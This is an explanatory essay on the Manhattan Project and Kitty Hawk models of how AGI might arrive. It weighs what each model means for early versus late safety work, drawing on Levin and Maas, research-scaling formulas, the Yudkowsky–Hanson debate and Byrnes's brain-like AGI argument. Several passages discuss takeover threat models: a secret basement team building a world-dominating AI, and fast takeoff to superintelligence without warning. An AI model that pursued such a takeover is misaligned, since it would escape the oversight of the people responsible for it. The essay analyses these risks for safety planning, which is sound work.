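# Manhattan Project and Kitty Hawk models of AI development, and what each means for the priority of safety work

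## The two models and the history behind their names

Two models of how human-level artificial intelligence might arrive take their names from the history of technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, represents a huge programme that succeeds by spending heavily and employing many people. Kitty Hawk, the village in North Carolina near which Wilbur and Orville Wright flew the first successful aeroplane in 1903, represents a few people with modest means and a decisive idea. The difference matters for AI safety because outsiders would probably notice a huge programme before it succeeded, and the programme could pay for its own precautions, while a small team might succeed before anyone else had thought to prepare.

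### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as capable as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Safety work covers the research, testing and rules meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend.

The timing of safety work matters a good deal. Early safety work happens before anyone knows which project will build AGI, or how. Late safety work is what the successful project does, or what others do for it, once AGI is in sight. For example, a mathematician who studies how some future self-modifying program could keep its goals fixed is doing early work, while an engineer who tests the particular system that is about to become AGI is doing late work, and has the great advantage of being able to examine that system directly. How much late work can happen depends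 on the warning time, which is the time between general recognition that AGI is near and its arrival. The recognition has to be general because a private hunch in one laboratory does not alert regulators, funders or other researchers.

In the large-project model, AGI comes from an effort with a very large budget and staff, while in the small-team model it comes from a few people with modest resources and a decisive idea.

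| | Large-project model | Small-team model |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Billions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of billions | What a start-up, a university group or a rich individual can find |
| Staff | Thousands or more, counting builders and suppliers | A handful to a few dozen |
| Visibility | Spending, construction and hiring are hard to hide, even where the research is secret | Easy to overlook, even if the team publishes |
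| Warning time | Probably months or years, at least for governments and people in the field | Possibly none before a working system exists |
| Actors able to do it | A few governments and the richest companies | Hundreds or thousands of groups, most of them unknown to any regulator |

The two models are the ends of a scale, and real cases can be hard to place between them. Suppose three researchers inside a giant company have the decisive idea, but it needs the company's data centres to run. Here that counts as a large project, because the cost keeps the number of possible actors low and the company can afford a safety staff. A project fits the small-team model only if it has both few people and modest means.

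### The bomb, 1939 to 1945

The Manhattan Project grew out of a letter warning President Roosevelt that the recent discovery of nuclear fission might make a new kind of bomb possible. Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939, though the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written it. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee, which began with only $6,000 for materials. He approved a serious programme in October 1941, the Army took charge in 1942, and in December of that year Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction. The first test explosion, code-named Trinity, followed in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

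The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, or between $28 billion and $37 billion in 2025 dollars, depending on the price index. In its peak year it took about 0.4% of American GDP, a share that would be around $120 billion today. Nearly 130,000 people worked on it at its height, few of them physicists. More than 90% of the money went to factories and producing the fissile material, and less than 10% to developing and making the weapons.

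Several conditions helped the Manhattan Project turn so much money into a bomb so fast. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, stress that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, so what remained was very hard engineering with a clear goal. Refugees from Central Europe had also brought an unusual share of the world's experts into one country, and a wartime state could put nearly all of them on a single task and frighten them with the thought of Hitler getting the bomb first. Martin and Halina conclude that the analogy with AI mostly fails, partly because researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI, whereas after Trinity everyone on the project knew that the bomb worked. They make this point about whether crash funding makes sense, but it also bears on warning time, because experts who disagree about what AGI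 looks like may well disagree about whether it is near, however large the project.

The bomb is also a less clear example of a visible project than the table suggests. Most Americans first heard of the project on 6 August 1945, when the White House announced the attack on Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had known of it for years. The Allies believed they were racing a German bomb programme, although Hitler's government had decided in June 1942 against a full-scale effort. So a large project leaves evidence, but only some people can detect it, and those people can also mistakenly conclude that a large project exists.

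### The aeroplane, 1899 to 1903

In May 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution to ask for whatever it could send him on flight. He and his brother paid for their experiments with the profits from their bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio. They flew a kite that year and took gliders to Kitty Hawk in 1900 and 1901. The second glider produced much less lift than they had calculated from the published tables, so they went home, built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 model wings.

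The Wrights' decisive idea was that a pilot would have to balance and steer all the time, as a cyclist does. Many of their rivals had put power first and hoped for a machine that would more or less balance itself. By 1902 the Wrights had a glider that its pilot could control in every direction, so they could make do with a poor engine. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one of about 12 horsepower. On 17 December 1903 the brothers made four flights, the first lasting 12 seconds and the last 59.

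The Wright brothers estimated that their whole effort cost about $1,000, not counting their own time. The Manhattan Project cost two million times as much in nominal dollars, or roughly a million times as much after adjusting for inflation between 1903 and 1945.

Samuel Langley had far more to spend than the Wrights. He headed the Smithsonian, was one of the best-known scientists in the country, and had flown unmanned steam-driven models over the Potomac in 1896. The War Department gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man, and the Smithsonian added about $20,000. His engine delivered around 52 horsepower, over four times as much as the Wrights' engine. His crew launched the aircraft by catapult from the roof of a houseboat on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. It went straight into the river both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

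The Kitty Hawk story is evidence about large budgets as well as small ones because Langley worked on flight in the same years as the Wrights, with seventy times their money. His budget paid for a strong engine, but the aircraft's pilot could barely control it. Without Langley's example, the Wrights' success might show only that flight was a cheap problem nobody had bothered to fund. This single comparison shows that a much richer project can lose, but not how often that happens.

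There was hardly any warning before the Wrights flew in 1903. Wilbur later admitted that in 1901, after their disappointing second glider, he had told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. Two days after Langley's first crash, and only ten weeks before the Wrights' flight, the *New York Times* guessed in an editorial that flight was one to ten million years away.

The Wright brothers went on flying in 1904 and 1905 over a pasture beside a trolley line outside Dayton, and in October 1905 they stayed up for 24 miles. Neighbours saw them, but the Army turned down their offers in 1905, and *Scientific American* openly doubted the reports in January 1906. Most people believed them only after the public flights of August and September 1908, Wilbur's near Le Mans in France and Orville's at Fort Myer in Virginia. The world thus had no advance warning of powered flight and recognized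 it almost five years after the first one. Secrecy explains part of the delay, since the brothers stopped flying for two and a half years to protect their invention, but disbelief explains more. The delay mattered little because the machine of 1903 could not stay up for a minute, and aircraft took another decade to matter in war. The comparison with AI depends partly on whether a first AGI would be as weak and improve as slowly.

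### How the contrast reached AI

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, used both models. According to Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, he joked in 1978 that AI would need three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's funding, along with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells and five Faradays. The joke reflected a view that AI needed both genius and money. Six years later, he spoke to the journalist George Johnson at a convention in Austin. Johnson (1984) reports in *Machinery of the Mind* that McCarthy thought brilliance might solve AI, "so that all we lack is one Einstein". McCarthy thought it more likely that the field resembled genetics, where about a century passed between Mendel's pea experiments and the discovery of the double helix.

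By 2010 people were asking for an AI Manhattan Project by name, though they did not always mean a project of that size. Enthusiasts often asked Ben Goertzel, who led an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, whether fast progress would need an "AGI Manhattan Project" or something smaller. He answered that year that 33 people with $5 million a year could build a system with roughly the abilities of a toddler in about five years. The total, $25 million, is about a thousandth of what the bomb cost. In the table's terms, Goertzel was describing a small team with decent funding, and the Manhattan Project served mainly as a comparison for size.

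Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the sharpest statement of the small-team picture in June 2011, in a public debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky was at the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said that he tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted to having stolen from someone else, according to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. In his scenario, a programming team much like the would-be AGI teams of the day finds some deep new insights, combines them with published science, and works in a basement for a while until it has built an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI then improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Government projects did not frighten him much, because he doubted that the problem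 needed more staff or computers. Hanson instead expected improvements to come from a large community of firms and researchers who copy from each other, so that no single team gets far ahead.

Someone in the audience then asked whether the team in the basement would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that it would not, and added, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement" (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). The room laughed, but this secrecy is the most worrying feature of the small-team model.

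The essay *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, which appeared online around 2013, suggests that people tend to credit inventions to solitary geniuses. It gives the example of the popular belief that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, which in fact took over 100,000 people to build. The essay contrasts the lone inventor with the large project but does not mention Kitty Hawk. It is unclear who first used that name as a label for the opposite of the Manhattan Project model.

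Later discussion was mostly about the large project. Martin and Halina report that Ron Brachman, who once ran a cognitive systems programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told a 2018 conference that giving an AI the competence of a three-year-old would probably require a Manhattan Project. This is nearly the same goal as Goertzel's toddler-level AI, at roughly a thousand times the price. Such a large difference between two informed people suggests how little anyone knew about how to reach that goal.

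In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed forecast of this kind. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he recalls that officials and fellow scientists at first dismissed Szilard's alarm, that most scientists came to share it as results accumulated, and that the government then acted. He expects AGI to follow the same course, with a consensus that it is near and then, by 2027 or 2028, some form of government project. His version of the large-project model therefore includes warning time. He writes that "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

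In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes this passage as a sign that Washington may want more control over AI development. Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a template because it drew on more of society. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks opposed any such push and proposed deterrence and international cooperation instead. All of them were arguing about what a government should do with a large project, and none considered that a small team might make that question irrelevant.

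### The argument in four steps

The small-team model keeps its importance for safety because of an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. If a small team builds AGI, the world gets little warning.
2. If there is little warning, there is little late safety work.
3. So whatever safety work exists beforehand has to suffice.
4. So the small-team case gives early safety work more value.

A precursor of this reasoning appears in the discussion under *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, wrote there that humanity would be better off if more research on safe AI had already been done when it became clear that AGI was around the corner. He did not think MIRI was the most likely to build AGI, and his point does not depend on a small team building it. His point even assumes that at some moment it will become clear that AGI is near. The four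 steps lead to the further claim that early work is worth *more* if no such moment comes.

*Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a future in which leading scientists start taking the danger seriously only late, when they realise that some laboratory will build AGI within months or years, and respond with a crash programme on alignment. The author does not claim that this is likely. Early work would still help in that world by showing researchers where to start, but it would not have to solve alignment by itself.

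None of the four steps is secure. Goertzel's own plans cast doubt on the first. He had concluded that he would probably need an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so striking that funders would finally pay for his 33 people, and a small team that must show its work to raise money gives some warning. The second step looks safer, and the argument could add that a small team would have little money for safety even if it had time. The third step assumes adoption, meaning that the team that builds AGI actually uses the safety work that exists. It also assumes that work done without knowing the eventual design will fit that design.

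The fourth step is the most questionable. Even if early work *must* suffice, it does not follow that it *can*, and if it has almost no chance of sufficing, adding a little more of it does almost no good. The value of early work also depends on how likely the small-team case is. Someone who gives that case one chance in a hundred could accept all four steps and still put most of the money into late work.

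## When more money and people speed up research

A small team's chance of building AGI depends largely on whether more money and staff can speed up progress. If they can, a rich project that starts late will still overtake a poor one. Otherwise, the rich project has only slightly better odds than anyone else and spends most of its budget on things that matter little, just as Langley spent much of his on an engine.

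### Surface area and the runway

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell that a Manhattan Project for AGI had become feasible. Their answer depends on the surface area of the research problem, meaning how far it can be split into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a few hard ideas, each dependent on the one before, so hiring more people does little to speed up the work. When the surface area is large, researchers have a list of separate questions, and a funder who pays for ten times as many laboratories can expect answers to far more of them each year.

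Levin and Maas give the atomic bomb as an example. They think that if the American government had decided in 1932 to spend 4% of GDP, or even 40%, on the military uses of nuclear physics, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet discovered fission, so nobody could have identified the tasks that the Manhattan Project later assigned, such as enriching uranium or designing the explosive lenses that squeeze a bomb's core. Ten years later those tasks were known, and 0.4% of GDP was enough to build a bomb.

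They define a runway as a period when the remaining problems are clear enough for massive funding to finish the job quickly. Their benchmark for massive funding is that same 0.4% of GDP, which both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme reached at their peaks. In the United States in 2020, that was about $80 billion a year. By "quickly" they mean cutting a decade or more of work to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with the Moon landing. Ordinary big science costs far less. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and even the International Space Station cost only $11 billion to $15 billion a year.

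Governments can misjudge when more money and people would speed up research. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as an attempt at what people would now call AGI. DARPA had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would require. Levin and Maas argue that even if nine such sprints start too early, it is worth preparing for the tenth if that one succeeds. That seems right, but nine false starts would also teach people to ignore the tenth, which would shorten the warning time.

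To judge from outside whether the field had reached the runway, Levin and Maas would look for an agreed list of sub-problems that together add up to AGI, and for good estimates of how performance grows with data, computing power and training time. They would ask how much of the remaining work needs equipment rather than discoveries, since a funder can double a data centre, but hiring twice as many first-rate researchers does not reliably produce twice as many theories. It also helps to have tests that give quick results and several ways round each obstacle, so that one dead end doesn't stop the whole project. Finally, they would watch people with inside knowledge, because a laboratory that suddenly asks for vastly more money has probably found a use for it.

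These signals matter for safety because they could provide warning. Levin and Maas hope that a shared set of measures would work as a fire alarm for AGI, but they also worry about how governments would respond. A government that concludes it can sprint to AGI will reason that its rivals can too, and may start at once even if it is unsure that the runway is there. That hurry could compromise safety. Safety research also has its own surface area, so funding that speeds up AGI development may not speed up safety work at the same rate.

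### Runway ahead, already on it, or no runway

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought AI research had most likely not yet reached the runway. On this view, some basic ingredients of human thought were still undiscovered, and steady research might find them over the coming decades.

The field might also have already reached the point where more money and people would speed up research, without researchers realizing it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had just released, might need only more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), more data and more computing power to reach AGI. Training it had cost an estimated $12 million. If only scaling remained, either governments had failed to notice their chance to build AGI or one of them had already started trying in secret.

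The remaining possibility was that there would be no runway. AI would keep improving at its usual pace, and no roadmap to AGI would ever appear. Then a single theoretical discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience, would turn existing technology into AGI and cost almost nothing to put into practice. A new paradigm (a new basic approach to building AI) of the kind the researcher Steven Byrnes expects might arrive this way.

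"No runway" corresponds to the small-team case. If the missing idea costs almost nothing to use, an $80 billion budget gives its owner little advantage, and whoever has the idea first can act on it. The match is imperfect, because someone at a giant company might have the idea first, or it might work only on machines that giant companies own. Levin and Maas also point out that nobody could establish in advance that there was no runway, since the only proof would be the sudden appearance of AGI.

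They consider it the least likely of the three, mainly because of precedent. Large-scale engineering completed the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the Large Hadron Collider and the LIGO gravitational-wave detector, and they see no reason in advance to expect AGI to be different. This argument is weaker than it looks, because everything on the list was a large project from the start. A fairer list would include goals that people had long wanted to reach, regardless of who reached them, such as powered flight.

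The rest of their evidence concerns what laboratories and governments were doing in 2020. Almost none of the leading laboratories claimed to have a full roadmap. None had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. There were no credible rumours of a secret government sprint. This is decent evidence that the field was not yet on a runway that people could recognise, but it does not count against "no runway", because if no roadmap is ever going to appear, nobody would have had one in 2020.

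Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the leading AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. By Levin and Maas's test, this suggests that the companies have found ways to turn money into progress, though investors can be wrong. It also contradicts Levin and Maas's assumption that only a few rich states could afford a project of that size.

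### Two formulas for the value of more staff

Two simple formulas make the idea of surface area more exact. Computer engineers call one of them Amdahl's law. Suppose that a share *s* of the work must happen in sequence, while any number of people can divide up the rest. Then N times the staff gives a speed-up of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If the whole job takes one person a year, the sequential part takes *s* years however many people work on it, and the rest takes (1 − *s*)/N years. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the same formula to AI's effect on science. If AI makes 40% of the work ninety times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast.

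With a hundred times the staff, research goes about 2 times faster if half the work is sequential and about 17 times faster if a twentieth of it is. The speed-up never exceeds 1/*s*, where *s* is the sequential share of the work, however many people are added.

| Sequential share of the work | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
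| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

*Speed-up compared with one person working alone.*

When half the work is sequential, a thousand people are only about 10% faster than ten, so a small team with a slight head start or slightly better judgement could easily beat them. When only a thousandth of the work is sequential, the thousand people are fifty times as fast as the ten, and even much better judgement is unlikely to make up for that. Nuclear weapons research had a very high sequential share in 1932 and a low one by 1942. In AI, some of the sequential work is waiting for training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues report that a single large run can take three months or more, which delays researchers who want to learn from one run before designing the next.

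Economists mostly use a different formula, in which the rate of progress grows in proportion to research effort raised to a power, λ. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. A hundred times the effort speeds up progress about 2.5 times when λ is 0.2, and about 32 times when λ is 0.75. Doubling the rate of progress takes 32 times the effort when λ is 0.2, and about 2.5 times when λ is 0.75.

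The power formula puts no limit on how much extra staff can speed up research, so it becomes unreliable for very large increases in staff. Chan and colleagues observe that the standard models built on it imply that infinite labour would yield infinite progress in finite time, which can't be right if some problems can't be solved until others are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on parallel work as a separate parameter, because the conventional model of AI research leaves it out. The power formula is probably good enough for a project that doubles its staff, but if a project multiplies its staff by a thousand, the limit in Amdahl's law may matter more than the exact value of λ.

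The worst fault of both formulas is that they treat researchers as interchangeable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the usual economic model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The formulas also assume that everyone is working on the right problem. With seventy times the Wrights' money, Langley should have been more than twice as fast as they were, even with λ as low as 0.2, but he was working on the wrong problem.

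### Published estimates

Older estimates of λ are mostly low, though they vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects several. Kortum's 1993 study of American patents gives 0.12 to 0.3, and work by Hall and colleagues in 1988 gives 0.16 to 0.34. Abdih and Joutz found 0.21 using international data. Porter and Stern compared rich countries in several ways and got values between 0.20 and 0.85. If λ is between 0.12 and 0.85, a hundred times the effort could produce 1.7 to 50 times the progress.

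The effect is hard to measure partly because many of these studies count patents, and a company that doubles its research may not file twice as many, even if it learns twice as much. Sequeira and Neves (2020) did a meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, because existing results varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of the methods, summarises their finding as fairly strong diminishing returns, which could mean that research is hard to do in parallel.

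Some economists use much higher values of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes λ = 3/4, a value taken from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), but acknowledges that λ is difficult to estimate for the whole economy.

Computer chips show why λ is difficult to estimate. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One explanation is that the extra researchers got in each other's way so badly that they added almost nothing, which would put λ near zero. Another is that chips became 18 times harder to improve while each researcher remained as useful as ever, so that λ is 1. Because effort and difficulty rose over the same years, the totals fit both explanations. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund a large project.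 If the chip industry had kept the number of researchers it had in the early 1970s, it would now be advancing at an eighteenth of its actual speed if λ is 1, but almost as fast as it actually is if λ is near zero.

Interest in λ has grown lately because AI systems may soon do research themselves, which would let a company turn computing power directly into researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. A thousandfold increase, from thousands of researchers to millions, would make research about 4 times as fast if λ is 0.2 and about 180 times as fast if λ is 0.75.

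Most recent studies of AI research report the ratio r = λ/β rather than λ alone, where β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find as the technology improves. When r is above 1, progress can keep accelerating if AI systems do all the research. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, although the 90% intervals range from 0.38 to 3.2. Tadepalli estimates a closely related ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which leaves almost complete uncertainty about whether progress would speed up or fade.

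These ratios do not show how much a project gains by hiring, because very different values of λ can give the same r. For example, r is 1.25 both when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32 and when λ is 1 and β is 0.8. Even within one model, λ can vary. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another. A hundred times the effort would give about 6 times the progress in the first case and less than twice in the second.

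Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ average 1.40 across the three areas. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers would produce about 630 times the progress. Crowding is unlikely to help researchers that much, and Tadepalli's model assumes that λ cannot exceed 1. The high estimate more likely reflects poor data. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the authors who had published in each area, which can miss people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly in the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware.

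A low λ for staff does not by itself show that a rich AI project would waste its money, because money buys computers as well as people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if researchers and computing power are poor substitutes for each other, adding researchers without adding computers raises total research effort only up to a limit. A large project can buy both, but a small team that multiplied its numbers by running AI researchers would soon reach that limit, because the AI researchers need computers to run on and more computers for their experiments.

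### Yudkowsky and Hallquist on adding scientists

Yudkowsky's doubts about large projects rest on a general view of science. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, he compared building a mind with building a star. People understand why a star is hard to build, since the builder has to gather a vast amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind felt hard because nobody knew how to do it, but Yudkowsky said the problem might only be confusing, and that nobody could tell how hard it would be once the confusion was gone. He thought the problem called for a few very bright people left alone to think, and that government was bad at arranging this.

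In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) claimed that human science "scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". He argued that the number of scientists had grown vastly, yet the world had not changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thought an extra decade was worth much more than extra people. He also noted that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, and inferred that the company expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make.

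One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, which chose its moves by majority vote, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky grants that the team played far better than its best members could have alone, but he thinks it lost because its members could share their thoughts only by talking, while everything Kasparov knew was in one head. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, which weakens the example. Chess is also about as sequential as a task can be, since nobody can work on move 40 before seeing move 39.

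Yudkowsky suggests that the poor returns might arise because problems are getting harder, discoveries have to come in order, or new theories have to wait for the old professors to retire. He also suggests, not very confidently, that an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", and that everyone else senses that the places are taken and stops trying. That would explain why a start-up of ten can seem as innovative as a company of ten thousand. On the whole he blames the bureaucracy of human science rather than the problems themselves. This weakens his case for small teams a little, because if bad management causes the poor returns, a well-managed large project could escape them.

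In his reply, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, Chris Hallquist agreed that research gains more from time than from people, and that doubling the number of researchers rarely solves a problem twice as fast. But he doubted that the returns were as bad as Yudkowsky claimed, and thought that much of the slowdown came from science problems getting harder. In his view, a bias towards lone geniuses leads people to underrate what additional researchers contribute. Thomas Edison is remembered as a brilliant inventor, though he had many people working for him at Menlo Park, and on one view the laboratory was his most important invention. Hallquist also noted that scientists share Nobel Prizes more often than they used to, and that single-author papers have almost disappeared.

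Yudkowsky accepted that Intel might be adding researchers at about the rate it needed to keep its pace as chips became harder to improve. But he thought this was unusual, because Intel is a centrally run company that plans ahead, while academic fields grow or shrink with the politics of funding. Hallquist suspected that Intel was typical. Seven years later, Bloom and colleagues found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms, which supports Hallquist's view. Their findings do not settle the larger dispute, because a field where researchers constantly get in each other's way would show much the same pattern.

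Hallquist's evidence about prizes and authors shows that people now do science in groups, but not that a group ten times as large would go faster. A paper with eight authors could easily come from a small team by the standards used here. A general bias towards lone geniuses also doesn't rule one out in a particular case. The balance between individuals and groups may vary by field too. One commenter on the essay thought that mathematics still depends much more on individuals than science does. Another suspected that the easiest path to AGI was to "just throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", as Google or a government might do with the computers of the 2040s, but hoped that a small group with rare philosophical ability could get there first.

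Yudkowsky and Hallquist disagree about the size of λ, and the published estimates vary too much to show who is closer to the true value. They do agree that it is below 1.

### One large project against many small teams

A low λ helps small teams as a group much more than it helps any particular one. Suppose that a hundred small teams compete with one project a hundred times the size of each, that AGI needs only a single discovery, and that each project's chance of making it in a given month is proportional to its speed. At λ = 0.2, the large project works 2.5 times as fast as any one small team, but the small teams' combined speed is 100 times that of one team, so the large project has about a 2% chance of being first. At λ = 0.75, it works 32 times as fast as a small team, and its chance rises to about 24%. Even at λ = 1, its chance is only 50%.

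If AGI needs twenty discoveries in a row, the large project would usually win, even at λ = 0.2. A team can be lucky once, but it is unlikely to be lucky twenty times running, so speed matters more than the number of competitors. This simple model leaves out a lot, including that teams read each other's papers. But it does show that poor returns to adding staff don't make the small-team model likely unless AGI is also only one or two discoveries away.

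## The case for and against a breakthrough by a small team

If AGI is only one or two discoveries away, a small team might well make them first. That alone would not make early safety work urgent. The argument for urgency combines two claims that people often conflate: that a few people with modest means will build AGI before any large project does, and that AGI will then become dangerous before governments, large companies and other researchers can react.

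The Wright brothers showed that a small team can make a breakthrough, but theirs took years to have much effect. Someone who worried in 1903 about bombing from the air could have waited until the public flights of 1908 and still had several years to prepare before aircraft mattered in war. If the first AGI is as feeble as the first aeroplane, there will still be time to prepare after a small team builds it.

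The speed claim can also be true without the small-team claim. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, a leading AI company automates its own research and the world changes radically within months. That leaves little time, but outsiders know which companies to watch, and those companies can pay for safety staff. The urgency argument holds only if a small team that nobody was watching builds AGI and nobody else has time to catch up.

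### Byrnes's argument for a new paradigm

Few people in AI safety still believe both claims. The most detailed recent defence is *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), which takes its subtitle from Yudkowsky's phrase "brain in a box in a basement". Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He thinks LLMs will never reach it, and expects someone to discover a different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI, probably in 5 to 25 years.

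Byrnes starts with what LLMs could not do in 2025. People can found a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. An LLM could do parts of that job, but only if people kept stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on course. Byrnes doesn't expect more training or better supporting software to change this. He states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay, although most of what follows depends on it.

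Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less a single learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. The design has to fit in the fairly small human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet the same design, without modification, let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about the cortex, but these conflict, and the simulations based on them are toy models.

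Byrnes thinks LLMs lack this core because they get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation quickly brings them up to what people already know, but helps them much less after that. Children do more than imitate. For example, deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one around them. Byrnes doubts that an LLM trained without any grammatical language would ever come up with grammar.

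Byrnes also expects the new paradigm to need much less computing power. Different kinds of neural network already need different amounts for the same performance, so today's trends may not apply to a very different algorithm. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would take a thousandth of that, and that a single gaming graphics chip might be enough even for training. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the chips that AI companies bought by the thousand for their data centres. Ten H100s running at full speed would perform a thousandth of GPT-4's training operations in a little over three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that many chips, and no regulator could keep track of them all.

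The brain is good evidence that some efficient learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that a few people will find it. By Byrnes's own account, researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. The estimate of the computing power needed is weaker still, because it depends on his views about which of the brain's computations matter. If it is too low by a factor of a thousand, brain-like AGI would cost as much to train as GPT-4 did, and the number of possible builders would fall from tens of thousands to perhaps a few dozen.

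### From unimpressive to superintelligent

In support of the speed claim, Byrnes guesses that reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research after the new paradigm first does something that impresses people and looks like a step towards AGI. Ten people could do that much research in three years at most. He says *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

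Byrnes compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and go by playing against itself. Because AlphaZero had no human games to copy, getting it to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but getting it from there to far beyond the best players took very little. He thinks an AI that reaches human understanding on its own will likewise keep improving, because anything that could stop it from surpassing people would already have stopped it from catching up with them.

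The system could also become much more capable than a human. Developers could give it more neurons than a brain has, run it faster, or make many copies that share what they learn. If they get stuck, they can look for tricks in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the details of the brain.

In calendar time, Byrnes expects the whole passage to take two years at most. He does not rule out that a single training run might produce both the first impressive system and the first superintelligence, perhaps within the same week. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think that this requires an AI that improves itself. He explains why with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

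rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect LLMs to take off suddenly usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes assumes that recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right paradigm, so that a handful of people will be enough.

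Byrnes also expects almost nobody to use the new systems before they become superintelligent. A cheap project doesn't need early customers to pay for its computers, and its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Superintelligence would then arrive in a world much like today's. A developer with a long lead and good secrecy could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

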